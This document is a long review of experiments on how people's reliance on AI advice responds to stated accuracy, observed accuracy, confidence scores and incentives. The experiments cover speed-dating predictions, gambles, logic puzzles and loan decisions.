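The experiment included a 10-cent bonus because people on flat pay might not care enough to think about the model's accuracy. The bonus had no detectable effect on agreement, switching or rated trust in either half, and the stated accuracy had about the same effect with and without it. With about 1,000 people at each pay level, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation, so the bonus probably had a much smaller effect than the stated accuracy did in the first half.

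The bonuses were large enough to matter next to the flat $1.50 payment. Someone who was right about 60% of the meetings without help would have earned $2.40 in bonuses by never switching answers and $3.20 by always following the model.

A model of effort offers one explanation for the null result. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. The person should accept the AI's answer when

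*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*).

Here *P*(AI) and *P*(H) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, *λ* measures the effort, *γ* is the reward for a right answer and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one. The last term is the loss of accuracy that a person will accept to avoid the work. Higher stakes make it smaller, so people should defer less to an AI that is worse than they are. In the speed-dating task, however, people made a prediction before they saw the advice. Because they had already made the effort, *λ* was close to zero, and so was the last term, whatever the stakes. Holstein and colleagues also cite research by Ho and colleagues in which performance pay improved work only on tasks where extra effort helps, and studying a dating profile for longer may not help much.

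More recent experiments have found that people ask AI for advice less often when money is at stake. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people answered six questions about small visual details in films and could ask an AI whose advice was nearly always wrong. Some earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They asked for advice on 4.9 questions on average, compared with 5.4 among people with nothing at stake. In a further study, the researchers repeated the stakes before every question, and the averages were 4.5 and 5.3. The speed-dating experiment used the same amount, but here people lost money for mistakes and had to decide whether to consult the AI.

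*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found a change in the other direction. Its 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in virtual creatures. One group stood to lose a £4.50 bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening, while the other stood to lose £1.50 and read that it was mild. The high-stakes group spent longer on the cases with AI advice and more often ended up with the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong. The sample was small, and the groups did not differ significantly when Johnson counted only the cases in which people had first disagreed with the AI.

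Higher stakes could therefore make people more wary of an AI or more likely to rely on it, depending on the situation. The speed-dating experiment tested only a small bonus with no penalty for errors. Yin and colleagues say that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might have an effect.

### Other tasks, users and periods

Yin and colleagues chose the task of predicting romantic interest because it needs no training. An experiment with lay participants cannot show whether an expert with a reliable sense of their own accuracy might give a stated figure more weight or less. People could also respond differently to the same percentage in a field where they distrust algorithms. Yin and colleagues cite work by Logg and colleagues in which people trusted predictions more, including predictions of romantic matches, when they believed that an algorithm had made them. Participants'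 age, gender and education generally made no difference.

The constant reminders probably made the stated figure more influential than it would be in ordinary use, where people may read it only once, in a product description. The experiment was also short. Participants made 40 predictions in one sitting and saw one score, and the model was 80% accurate in both halves. Yin and colleagues do not establish how long people would need to notice that a model they used regularly was much less accurate than its stated figure.

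## Speed dating: when the model does much worse or better than stated

In the first speed-dating experiment, every participant saw the same halfway score of 80%. The stated accuracies still had some effect afterwards, but all were within 20 points of that score. Yin and colleagues ran two more experiments in which the score was sometimes much further from the stated accuracy.

### Scores of 55% and 100%

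The second experiment had 757 new participants, all paid a flat $1.50. In one version, the model was right on 11 of the first 20 meetings, so the feedback screen showed 55%; in the other, it was right on all 20. In each version, some participants had read that the model was 60% accurate and others that it was 90% accurate. Each figure was the true accuracy of a real model, and the researchers again chose meetings for which the two models made the same predictions. Participants then made another 20 predictions, and the model was as accurate as in the first half.

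Before feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% accurate followed it more than people who had read that it was 60% accurate, in both versions. This difference remained after feedback that the model had scored 100%. After feedback that it had scored 55%, the two groups did not differ significantly in agreement (*p* = 0.506), switching (*p* = 0.515) or rated trust. The *p*-value is the chance of finding a gap at least this large if the stated accuracy made no difference, and researchers usually call a gap significant when *p* is below 0.05.

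A *p*-value depends on both the size of the gap and the number of people, so you can estimate the gap from the *p*-value if you know the group sizes. If the 757 people formed four equal groups, the gaps between those who had read a stated accuracy of 60% and those who had read 90% were roughly as follows, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Version and measure | Before the feedback screen | After it |
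|---|---|---|
| Score of 55%, switch fraction | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Score of 55%, agreement fraction | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Score of 100%, switch fraction | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Score of 100%, agreement fraction | 0.42 | 0.36 |

A perfect score hardly reduced the effect of the stated figure, while a score of 55% removed most of it. Comparing the two versions is risky because they used different meetings and the gaps already differed before anyone had seen a score. However, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave everyone the same second-half predictions and also found that the stated figure affected switching more after a high score than after a low one.

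### An effect too small to detect

The stated accuracy may still have mattered after people saw the model get 55% right. With about 190 people in each group, the measured gap of 0.07 has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. If that gap was in the expected direction, the true gap could be as large as 0.27.

In the first experiment, the gap in switching between people who had read a high accuracy figure and the rest was still about 0.24 after the model scored 80%. An effect of that size would have had only about a 65% chance of reaching significance with the second experiment's group sizes, so that experiment cannot rule out that the stated figure mattered as much after a 55% score as after 80%. But its data make it very unlikely that the effect after 55% was as large as the 0.50 found after a perfect score.

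### A wider range of figures

The third experiment tested the effect of the score itself. Its 1,042 participants read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% on the first 20 meetings. In the second half, everyone got the same 20 predictions, 16 of them right, so any consistent difference between the groups in that half had to come from what they had read or seen earlier.

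The score had a significant effect on agreement, switching and rated trust, whichever figure people had read. If half of the participants read each figure, the *p*-values imply that the score explained about 7% of the variation in switching among people who had read 50% and about 8% among those who had read 90%. The stated figure explained slightly less in the first experiment, even before feedback. The comparison is loose because these shares depend on which figures and scores the researchers chose, but a score from only 20 cases clearly had a considerable influence.

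The effect on agreement was much smaller, accounting for about 1% and 2% of the variation, because the score cannot change how often people agree with the model before they see its advice.

The three models made different predictions in the first half, so the groups differed in more than the score they were shown. People working with the 55% model also saw nine wrong predictions, some of which may have looked odd. Seeing these predictions probably mattered less than seeing the score, since Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiments suggest that people learn little about an adviser's accuracy from its advice alone.

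The stated figure also mattered in the second half, even among people who had seen the model score 55%. This seems to contradict the second experiment, in which the stated figure had no detectable effect after people saw the same score. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the stated figures they compared, which were 50% and 90% in the third experiment and 60% and 90% in the second.

Suppose that after a score of 55%, each extra ten points of stated accuracy raised switching by 0.08 standard deviations. The difference in switching between stated accuracies of 50% and 90% would then be 0.32 standard deviations, which the third experiment had about an 85% chance of detecting. The difference between 60% and 90% would be 0.24, which the second experiment had about a 65% chance of detecting. About three times in ten, the third experiment would find an effect and the second would miss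 it, even though stated accuracy affected switching in the same way in both.

Another possible explanation is that people took 50%, but not 60%, as a warning to ignore the advice, because a 50% accurate model does no better than a coin toss on a two-option question. The model's accuracy in the second half may also have mattered. After the 55% score, it was right on 11 of the next 20 meetings in the second experiment and 16 of the next 20 in the third. Participants who could spot some of the bad predictions would have had more reason to reject the advice in the second experiment, whatever figure they had read. The published comparisons do not show which of these differences mattered most.

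### Three possible comparisons

Yin and colleagues also looked at how individual participants changed between the two halves. They considered three rules that people might follow after seeing their own score and the model's:

- **Stated with observed:** People rely on the model more if it did better than its stated accuracy, and less if it did worse.
- **Self with stated:** They rely on it more if its stated accuracy is higher than their own score, and less if it is lower.
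- **Self with observed:** They rely on it more if it scored higher than they did, and less if it scored lower.

These rules often predict the same change, so the useful cases are those where they disagree. The table gives three such cases, each with an example of the participant's own score.

| Rule or result | Read 95%, saw 80%, scored 60% | Read 60%, saw 80%, scored 70% | Read 90%, saw 55%, scored 50% |
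|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with observed | Less reliance | More | Less |
| Self with stated | More | Less | More |
| Self with observed | More | More | More |
| What people did | More | More | No clear change |

In the first experiment, people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate agreed with it more after seeing it score 80%, although the first rule predicts they would agree less. Half of the participants judged the two sets of meetings in the opposite order, so easier meetings in the second half cannot explain the rise.

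The other two rules are harder to separate, because nearly everyone in the first experiment scored below both the model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy. Yin and colleagues picked out the 176 people who scored above the stated figure but below the observed 80%. Those who had read that the model was 60% accurate got 13, 14 or 15 of the 20 meetings right, and those who had read 70% got 15 right. If these people were comparing themselves with the stated figure, they should have relied on the model less.

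Participants relied on the model more. In the two groups that had read a stated accuracy of 60%, which had 75 and 71 members, the average switch fraction rose by 15 and 11 percentage points. It rose by about 22 points in each of the two groups that had read 70%, but these had only 14 and 16 members and the rises were not significant. Agreement rose by 0.5 to 5 points across the four groups, and two of the four rises were significant.

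The smaller rises in agreement may partly come from the way Yin and colleagues selected these people, since someone who did well in the first half will tend to do slightly worse in the second. When people are less accurate, their initial answers match an accurate model's less often, so agreement would have fallen slightly if they had kept switching at the same rate.

The remaining explanation is that people compare their own score with the model's, which Yin and colleagues consider the best match for the data. But the first experiment hardly tests this explanation's distinctive prediction, that people who beat the model will rely on it less, because very few people beat it. For everyone else, the explanation makes the same prediction as a simpler rule, that people follow a model more after learning that it scored 80%.

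### The exception

The third case in the table, from the second experiment, covers people who had read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55% and had scored even lower themselves. By the third rule, they should have relied on the model more. Their agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points, but their switch fraction fell by 1.2 percentage points and their trust rating fell by about a third of a point on the ten-point scale. None of these changes was significant.

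Yin and colleagues suggest that when a model's stated and observed accuracy differ widely, people give less weight to how its score compares with their own. They also mention surprise, confusion and cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs) as possible influences. A person who has just learned that a "90% accurate" model got nine out of 20 wrong may distrust all information about it, including evidence that it is slightly more accurate than they are.

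Statistical caution could produce the same behaviour. If a participant got ten meetings right and the model got eleven, that difference is almost no evidence of which of them will do better on the next 20.

Another possibility is that people compare the model's accuracy with their own both before and after the feedback, which changes their estimates of both. Suppose participants initially expect to get 80% right. Someone told that the model is 95% accurate then expects it to beat them by 15 points. After learning that the model scored 80% and they scored 60%, they see a lead of 20 points and should rely on it a little more. Someone told 90% initially expects a lead of ten points, which shrinks to five after they learn that the model scored 55% and they scored 50%. This would explain why reliance rose in the first case but not in the third, without assuming any special reaction to the model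 falling short of its stated accuracy.

Yin and colleagues did not ask participants how well they expected to do, so we cannot use their data to test this account against theirs. The feedback screen also always showed both scores. Showing some people only the model's score and others only their own would reveal how much of the change came from a higher opinion of the model and how much from lower confidence in themselves. No group continued without feedback, so part of the rise in reliance could have come from practice or tiredness. These are unlikely to explain all of it, because the people in the exception had as much practice and their reliance did not clearly rise.

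Feedback does not always raise people's reliance on an accurate adviser. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied heavily on the chatbot at first, and their reliance fell when it was wrong but did not grow when it was right. Many speed-dating participants had rarely switched to the model's prediction before feedback, so a good score had much more room to raise their reliance.

### When to stop believing the stated figure

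A model that is really 90% accurate will score 80% or lower on 20 cases about 13% of the time, so such a score could easily be bad luck. It will score 55% or lower only about six times in 100,000, so a score that low is strong evidence that the stated figure does not apply.

Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a belief given new evidence, shows how much each score should change someone's mind. Suppose a person starts out 90% sure that the stated accuracy applies to the meetings in front of them. If it doesn't, they think the true accuracy is equally likely to be any value from 50% to 100%.

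A model that is 90% accurate has a probability of 0.00005 of getting exactly 11 out of 20 right. If the accuracy could be anything from 50% to 100%, the probability is 0.064, about 1,200 times as high. The person began with odds of nine to one in favour of the stated figure, and should end with odds of about 130 to one against it. For 16 out of 20, the two probabilities are 0.090 and 0.095, so the person should remain almost as sure of the stated figure as before.

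The next table shows the accuracy this person should expect from the model after each score, and what happened to the effect of the stated accuracy in the first two experiments.

| Model's score | Expected accuracy if they had read 60% | Expected accuracy if they had read 90% | Effect of the stated figure after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | 60% | 60% | Not detectable |
| 16 of 20 | 64% | 89% | Significant, about half its earlier size |
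| 20 of 20 | 95% | 90% | Significant, close to its earlier size |

After a person sees the model get 11 out of 20 right (55%), the stated accuracy they read should no longer matter, but after 16 out of 20 (80%) it should still matter a good deal. Participants roughly behaved this way, so it can be reasonable that they stopped using the stated accuracy in the first case but not in the second.

Their behaviour after a perfect score does not fit. A model that is really 60% accurate gets all 20 right only about four times in 100,000, so a score of 100% is about as strong evidence against a stated 60% as a score of 55% is against a stated 90%. Someone who had read 60% should therefore disregard that figure and expect slightly higher accuracy than someone who had read 90%. But people who had read 60% still followed the model much less than people who had read 90%.

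The participants seem to have corrected an overstated accuracy more fully than an understated one, though this conclusion is tentative because the effect after a score of 55% is uncertain. Greater faith in the stated figure cannot explain the difference. A person who was 99.99% sure of that figure at the start would have as much reason to keep believing 90% after a score of 55% as to keep believing 60% after a perfect score.

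Barg-Walkow and Rogers found a similar imbalance with their automated aid. Here, however, the difficulty of noticing an absence of errors cannot explain it, because the feedback screen showed participants the total. They may have treated a perfect score as luck, or been more willing to believe bad news about a model than good news.

### Descriptions and experience in other choices

Psychologists have studied a similar question with gambles, where people can learn the odds from a description, such as "an 80% chance of five points", or from experience, by choosing repeatedly and seeing what they win. In *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) concluded that people neglect the description once they get feedback, however simple or complex the choice is. Learning models that used only the observed outcomes could account for people's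 decisions.

If the same were true of AI advice, a stated accuracy would matter only until the first results came in. But Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*, point out a problem with the evidence. The descriptions in the earlier study were accurate, so they matched the feedback. People would have made much the same choices whether they used the description or ignored it.

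Weiss-Cohen and colleagues therefore gave some people false labels for the chance that a risky option would pay out. In their first experiment, participants chose 100 times between a button that always paid two points and a risky one that paid five points or nothing. After each choice, they saw what both buttons would have paid. When the risky button actually paid out 80% of the time, participants chose it on 94% of the last 20 trials with a correct label, 90% with no label and 80% with a false label of 20%. When it paid out 20% of the time, they chose it on 31% of the last 20 trials with a false label of 80%, 21% with a correct label and 16% with no label.

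The false labels therefore still had some effect after 80 rounds of feedback, although the instructions had warned people that their winnings might differ from the stated odds and told them to judge by what they won. The labels mattered less when following them meant giving up more points. In a second experiment, the risky button gave six points 80% of the time, which made it much better than the safe one. By the last 20 trials, people chose it about 97% of the time even when it was labeled 40%.

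A third experiment, with 240 people, varied how far the label was from the truth. The risky button gave four points half the time, so the two buttons were worth the same on average.

| Stated chance of winning | Risky choices in the last 20 trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 41% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% (correct) | 48% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 99% | 52% |
| No label | 50% |

The most extreme labels had less effect than the moderate ones, though the difference between 75% and 99% could be due to chance. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues conclude that people discount a description when experience makes it implausible. Their model values each option as

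value = *w* × described value + (1 − *w*) × experienced value,

where *w* is the weight on the description. This weight starts at 1, when people have no experience to use, and falls as the outcomes make the description less believable. In the version that fitted people's choices best, it levelled off at between 0.15 and 0.30. A model with a constant weight of 0.23 fitted almost as well, so the evidence that people use descriptions at all is much stronger than the evidence about how the weight changes.

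This helps to explain why a stated accuracy of 90% lost most of its influence after a score of 55%. It also makes it less surprising that a stated 60% still influenced people after a perfect score. By the last 20 trials of the third gambling experiment, people with the 25% label had seen the risky button win about 40 times in 80, which would happen about once in a million if the label were true. The label still reduced their risky choices by 15 percentage points. Following it did not lower their average winnings, however, whereas speed-dating participants who kept rejecting a perfect model's advice gave up correct answers.

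Gamblers see each result as it happens, and people may give extra weight to what they experience this way. Shlomi (2014), in *Subjective integration of probabilistic information from experience and description*, tested this with two samples of equal size from a bag of red and blue chips. Participants watched one sample chip by chip and read a summary of the other, then estimated the percentage of red chips in the bag. The two samples deserved equal weight, but the 162 people in the first experiment gave the one they had watched an average weight of 0.60. Of these people, 65 clearly favoured the sample they had watched, 19 clearly favoured the summary, and the rest showed no reliable preference.

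Participants in the speed-dating experiments saw only a total score for the model, so watching results come in cannot explain why that score influenced them so much. They may have given it extra weight because it came from meetings they had just judged themselves, or because it appeared next to their own score.

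## Confidence scores: adding a second performance number

A stated accuracy and a score after 20 cases both describe a model's answers as a group. Many AI systems also attach a confidence score to each answer, which is the system's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. A weather model that is right on 80% of days might give tomorrow's forecast a confidence score of 95% and the next day's only 55%. Because the score changes from case to case, it can help people decide when to rely on the model more or less than usual, which a single overall figure can't do.

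Confidence scores are calibrated when they match the model's real accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. A model that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help people decide which answers to rely on. For that, right answers need higher scores than wrong ones, which Li and Steyvers (2025) call metacognitive sensitivity in *Beyond Accuracy*.

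### Three numbers in the dating task

Rechkemmer and Yin gave people all three numbers. Their 1,224 participants did the speed-dating task and read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate. The halfway feedback screen showed a model score of 55% or 95%. Each prediction also came with a confidence score. About half the participants saw only scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and the rest saw only scores between 0.8 and 1. This made eight groups of about 150 people each.

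The predictions and scores came from four real models. In the first half, groups whose model had the same observed accuracy saw the same predictions. In the second half, everyone saw the same 20 predictions, 16 of them right, and each came with a reminder of both accuracy figures.

Rechkemmer and Yin also measured belief separately from behaviour. After each final answer, participants estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model's prediction was right, and they could raise this estimate without changing any of their answers.

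### Belief and behaviour before feedback

The table gives first-half effects (Cohen's d) for the groups whose model got 11 of 20 right, and the rise in percentage points where Rechkemmer and Yin report it. Participants in these groups had not yet seen the model's score.

| Measure | High rather than low confidence | Stated 90% rather than 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.72 (7.2 points) | 0.26 (2.7 points) |
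| Agreement fraction | 0.12 | 0.17 (2.9 points) |
| Switch fraction | 0.15 | 0.17 (5.5 points) |
| Trust rating | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Rechkemmer and Yin conclude that confidence scores changed people's beliefs but did not reliably change their behaviour. For switching, this conclusion depends on a very small difference. The effects of confidence (95% interval −0.01 to 0.31) and stated accuracy (0.01 to 0.34) were about the same size, but only the interval for stated accuracy excludes zero.

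In the groups whose model got 19 of 20 right, stated accuracy had a clearly larger effect on switching than confidence scores did (0.30 against 0.06), but the two effects on agreement were also similar in these groups. Averaged over all eight groups, the effects on agreement were 0.14 for confidence and 0.16 for stated accuracy, with a margin of error of about 0.11. High confidence scores therefore probably made people agree with the model slightly more often before feedback.

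Cohen's d also exaggerates the contrast between belief and behaviour, because people varied much less in their average belief than in how often they switched. The published figures imply standard deviations of about 10 percentage points for belief and 32 for switching. An effect of 0.15 on switching is therefore about five points, which is fairly close to the 7.2-point rise in belief.

The stated accuracy raised switching as much as confidence did but raised belief much less, which is still odd. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people switch only when their belief in a prediction passes a threshold. On a two-option question, a sensible threshold is 50%, so a rise from 45% to 52% should change the answer, but a rise from 60% to 67% should not. This could explain the result if high confidence scores mostly raised belief in predictions that people already agreed with.

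They also suggest anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen. Participants read a confidence score between 0 and 1 and then had to rate almost the same thing on the same scale, so the way the question was asked may have caused part of the rise in belief.

### How far observed accuracy dominates

After feedback, confidence scores still raised belief but had no detectable effect on anything else. The next table gives the second-half effects from Rechkemmer and Yin. The observed accuracy levels were 40 points apart and the stated levels were 30 points apart, so the last two columns give each effect per ten-point difference in accuracy.

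| Measure | Confidence | Stated | Observed | Stated, per ten points | Observed, per ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Switch fraction | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Trust rating | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Rechkemmer and Yin say that observed accuracy affected behaviour and rated trust far more than the other two numbers did. The conversion reduces its effect on switching from about four times that of stated accuracy to about three times. That difference is still far too large to be due to chance, as is the difference in rated trust. The differences per point in agreement and belief are small enough that they could be due to chance.

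A high stated accuracy raised switching mainly when the model had also scored well (interaction *d* = 0.41). Together with the average effect of 0.19, this implies that stated accuracy had an effect of about 0.40 among people who had seen the model score 95%, and almost none among those who had seen it score 55%. The effect of 0.40 is about 0.13 per ten percentage points of stated accuracy, or two thirds of the average effect of ten points of observed accuracy.

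The near-zero effect after a score of 55% also helps explain a discrepancy in the 2019 dating experiments. After the same score, stated accuracy had a detectable effect when people had read 50% or 90%, but not when they had read 60% or 90%. Rechkemmer and Yin used 60% and 90% with twice as many people, and their estimate has a margin of error of about 0.16 either way. An effect of 0.24, which would have reconciled the two earlier results, therefore looks unlikely. More plausibly, people took a stated 50% as a warning to ignore the model. This is not certain, because the confidence scores might also have drawn some attention away from the stated accuracy.

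Even the comparison per point is slightly biased against stated accuracy. Before seeing advice, participants were right on 53.6% of the first 20 meetings, and the feedback screen showed them their own score. A model that scored 55% was barely better than a typical participant, whereas both stated figures were high enough for participants to expect some gain from following the model. An experiment that used 60% and 90% for both stated and observed accuracy would allow a fairer comparison.

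Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that people relied too much on a score from only 20 cases, but their design could not show this. In half of the groups, the stated accuracy and the score nearly matched. In the others, they were too far apart for luck to be a likely explanation. A model that is 60% accurate would get at least 19 of 20 cases right only about once in 1,900 sets of 20, so people in those groups had good reason to prefer the score. A score of 80% after a stated accuracy of 90% would better test whether people overreact to a short run.

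### When confidence is the only number

One of Rechkemmer and Yin's explanations for the weak effect of confidence on behaviour is that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. If so, confidence should matter more when people have no accuracy figure. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found a large effect in that situation. In their first experiment, 126 people identified the city in a photograph with help from an AI whose accuracy was fixed at 70%. They were not told its accuracy and received no feedback. They adopted 40% of its advice when its average confidence was 60%, 57% when it was 70%, and 70% when it was 80%.

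Their behaviour changed, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with forecasts of rain and loan repayment. Adjusting the displayed probabilities changed how closely people's decisions followed the forecasts, but not how much they said they trusted the model.

The photograph experiment also shows that wrong confidence scores can make advice less helpful. Advice from the AI with 70% average confidence raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 6.5 for the underconfident AI and 7.2 for the overconfident one. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three quarters now recognised the problem, but with the overconfident AI the adoption rate fell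 to 46%, and people rejected more of both its right and its wrong advice. Accuracy did not improve significantly over the first experiment.

### Scores that could not separate right from wrong

The range of scores may better explain the weak effect in the dating task. Participants in a high-confidence group saw a score of at least 0.8 on every prediction, so every score was a reason to follow the model. The scores worked much like another overall accuracy figure, and the experiment measured only whether people shown a higher set of scores followed the model more.

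Many of these scores were also badly calibrated. In the first half, the high scores averaged at least 25 points too high for the model that got 55% right, and the low scores averaged at least 15 points too low for the model that got 95% right. Across all 40 predictions, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.18 to 0.28 for three of the four models, which was not statistically significant. It was 0.64 for the fourth, so people who used that model could have benefited from following its more confident predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin compare group averages, which don't show whether people benefited in this way.

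*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which 72 participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who were shown the AI's confidence scores each saw values from the whole range between 50% and 100%. They relied on the AI more when its confidence was high, while those who did not see the scores relied on it about equally at every level. Yet the scores did not make final answers detectably more accurate. The AI was more accurate than the participants at every confidence level, so always following it was still the best policy. A score can improve on that policy only if the person is the better judge in some cases.

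Li and Steyvers deliberately created such cases. Their 110 participants watched moving dots and picked the most common of four colours. Working alone, they were right 55% of the time. Each worked with one of five AIs for 100 trials and learned the right answer after every trial. The table shows how well each AI's confidence scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

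| AI's accuracy | Chance that the right answer has the higher score | People's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% (no separation) | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 78% |

Someone choosing between the first and last AIs on overall accuracy alone would have picked the 66% one and could expect to do about 11 points worse than with the other. The groups had only 21 to 23 members, but the improvement with better confidence scores was highly significant.

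Feedback on every case probably helped, because it lets people learn what a score means. In a later experiment from *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right from its confidence score alone. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, and with an underconfident AI it rose from 62% to 88%. When Li and Steyvers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant a wrong answer was more likely, 44% of participants largely failed to learn the pattern. The scores in this experiment were unusually informative, since a perfect judge could have used them to reach 97% accuracy. The dating participants had less informative scores and no feedback on individual predictions, so they had little chance to learn the same way.

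### Misleading labels on logic puzzles

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, varied the AI's stated confidence from answer to answer, regardless of its real accuracy. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each, and scripted an AI to be right on ten. People answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer.

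The researchers called a confidence label calibrated if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it was the reverse. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated labels, and the other five had medium-confidence labels. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by only two on those with miscalibrated labels.

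The miscalibrated labels caused two kinds of error. The table gives the odds of the harmful response relative to the odds of the helpful one, so a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

| Situation | Calibrated label | Miscalibrated label |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person right at first: gave up the right answer or kept it | 0.14 (low confidence) | 0.46 (high confidence) |
| AI right, person wrong at first: kept the wrong answer or corrected it | 0.54 (high confidence) | 6.29 (low confidence) |

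Wrong advice labeled as high-confidence led more people to abandon a right answer, though most still kept it. Labeling right advice as low-confidence had a more striking effect, because most people who needed the correction refused it. Such refusals matter a lot on hard puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone solved about 26% of the puzzles, so they had many more wrong answers to correct than right ones to lose.

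Fregosi and colleagues conclude that well-calibrated confidence improves decisions, but none of their participants used a well-calibrated system. Everyone saw both kinds of label mixed together, and the high and low labels matched whether the answer was correct on only eight of 15 puzzles, little better than chance. Calibration is also a property of many answers together. A well-calibrated system that gives ten answers with 90% confidence should get about one wrong, so a single error is not a sign of bad calibration. The experiment does show that people follow confidence labels, and that this improves their decisions when the label is right and worsens them when it is wrong.

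The size of the difference is less certain. The two conditions used different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the difference could come from one set being harder. Only correct advice can raise accuracy, so the difference also depends on how often the advice was correct in each condition.

Participants barely noticed which labels were misleading. On a four-point scale, they rated the usefulness of calibrated advice at 2.21 and miscalibrated advice at 2.09. They rated high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87, a much wider gap.

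People may become more suspicious of unjustified confidence when they can compare models. In an image-classification experiment reported in *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025), each participant used models with different combinations of accuracy and confidence. In most cases, people trusted a model less, and did worse with it, when it was inaccurate but highly confident. In Rechkemmer and Yin's dating experiment, each participant used only one model, and they found no sign that the effect of confidence on switching depended on observed accuracy (*p* = 0.711).

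High confidence can make people follow a model's advice less closely. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether written statements were true, with advice from a model that was 54% or 89% accurate. People followed the more accurate model more, but they deviated further from either model's predictions when its confidence was high, especially when it called a statement a lie. Some of this could be arithmetic, since a person who always gives a cautious rating will be further from an extreme prediction than from a moderate one. That doesn't explain the stronger effect for lies, which Loconte and colleagues suggest arises because people tend to assume honesty and a false accusation has social consequences.

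## Loan decisions: whether understanding the figure changes reliance

In the first speed-dating experiment, people who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate still kept their own answer more than half the time when they disagreed with it. Perhaps the percentage meant little to them. He and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility by explaining an accuracy figure with comparisons from everyday life. The explanations did not help, and they concluded that people probably rely too little on an AI because they overrate their own ability.

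### The loan task

Participants approved or rejected loan applications using twelve facts about each one, such as the applicant's income and credit history. They first decided alone, then decided again after seeing the AI's choice. Each person judged ten applications and earned £1.50, plus 10p for every correct final decision.

He and colleagues chose many cases that people find hard. In a pilot, 20 people working without the AI got only 43% of the cases right, less than the 50% expected from a coin toss. They got 68% of the easy cases right and 20% of the hard ones, so the facts in the hard cases must have pointed most people to the wrong answer.

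The main experiment had 281 participants in three randomly assigned groups. One group of 87 saw only the AI's choice, and a second group of 92 also read that the AI was 75% accurate. The other 102 read the same figure with an analogy comparing the AI's reliability to that of the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or five-day weather forecasts, or to the punctuality of French trains. The AI was right on seven of the ten cases.

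Everyone also rated their own numeracy, meaning their skill and ease with numbers. If people underuse an AI because they don't understand percentages, the analogies should help less numerate people most.

### No detectable effect of the figure

Average final accuracy was 54% without a figure, 55% with the figure alone and 48% with an analogy. The first two did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.345). He and colleagues found no significant differences among the three groups in agreement, switching, relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance. They also found none in four measures of trust, including how reliable and understandable people found the AI.

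This is weak evidence that the figure had no effect. With groups this small and a strict significance threshold (0.0125), a comparison of the first two groups had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which is about the size of the difference in switching between the high and low accuracy figures in the speed-dating task. Accuracy is an even less sensitive measure, because if people switch without knowing which advice is right, switching ten percentage points more often raises their accuracy by less than three points here.

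A null result could also have been expected from the speed-dating experiment, where only figures of 90% and 95% clearly increased reliance. He and colleagues avoided such high figures because they wanted participants to face a real risk in following the AI. They therefore did not test whether a better understanding would make people follow a 95% accurate AI more, although low reliance on such systems was part of what they wanted to explain. People in the first group may also have assumed that the AI was about 75% accurate, in which case the second group learned nothing new from the figure.

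Participants in all three groups would have done better by always following the AI, which would have made them right 70% of the time. 84% of them switched at least once, so they did not simply ignore it. They made about 4.8 errors each, about half from ending up with the AI's wrong answer and half from rejecting its right one. Their final answers therefore matched the AI's roughly 79% of the time when it was wrong and only 65% of the time when it was right.

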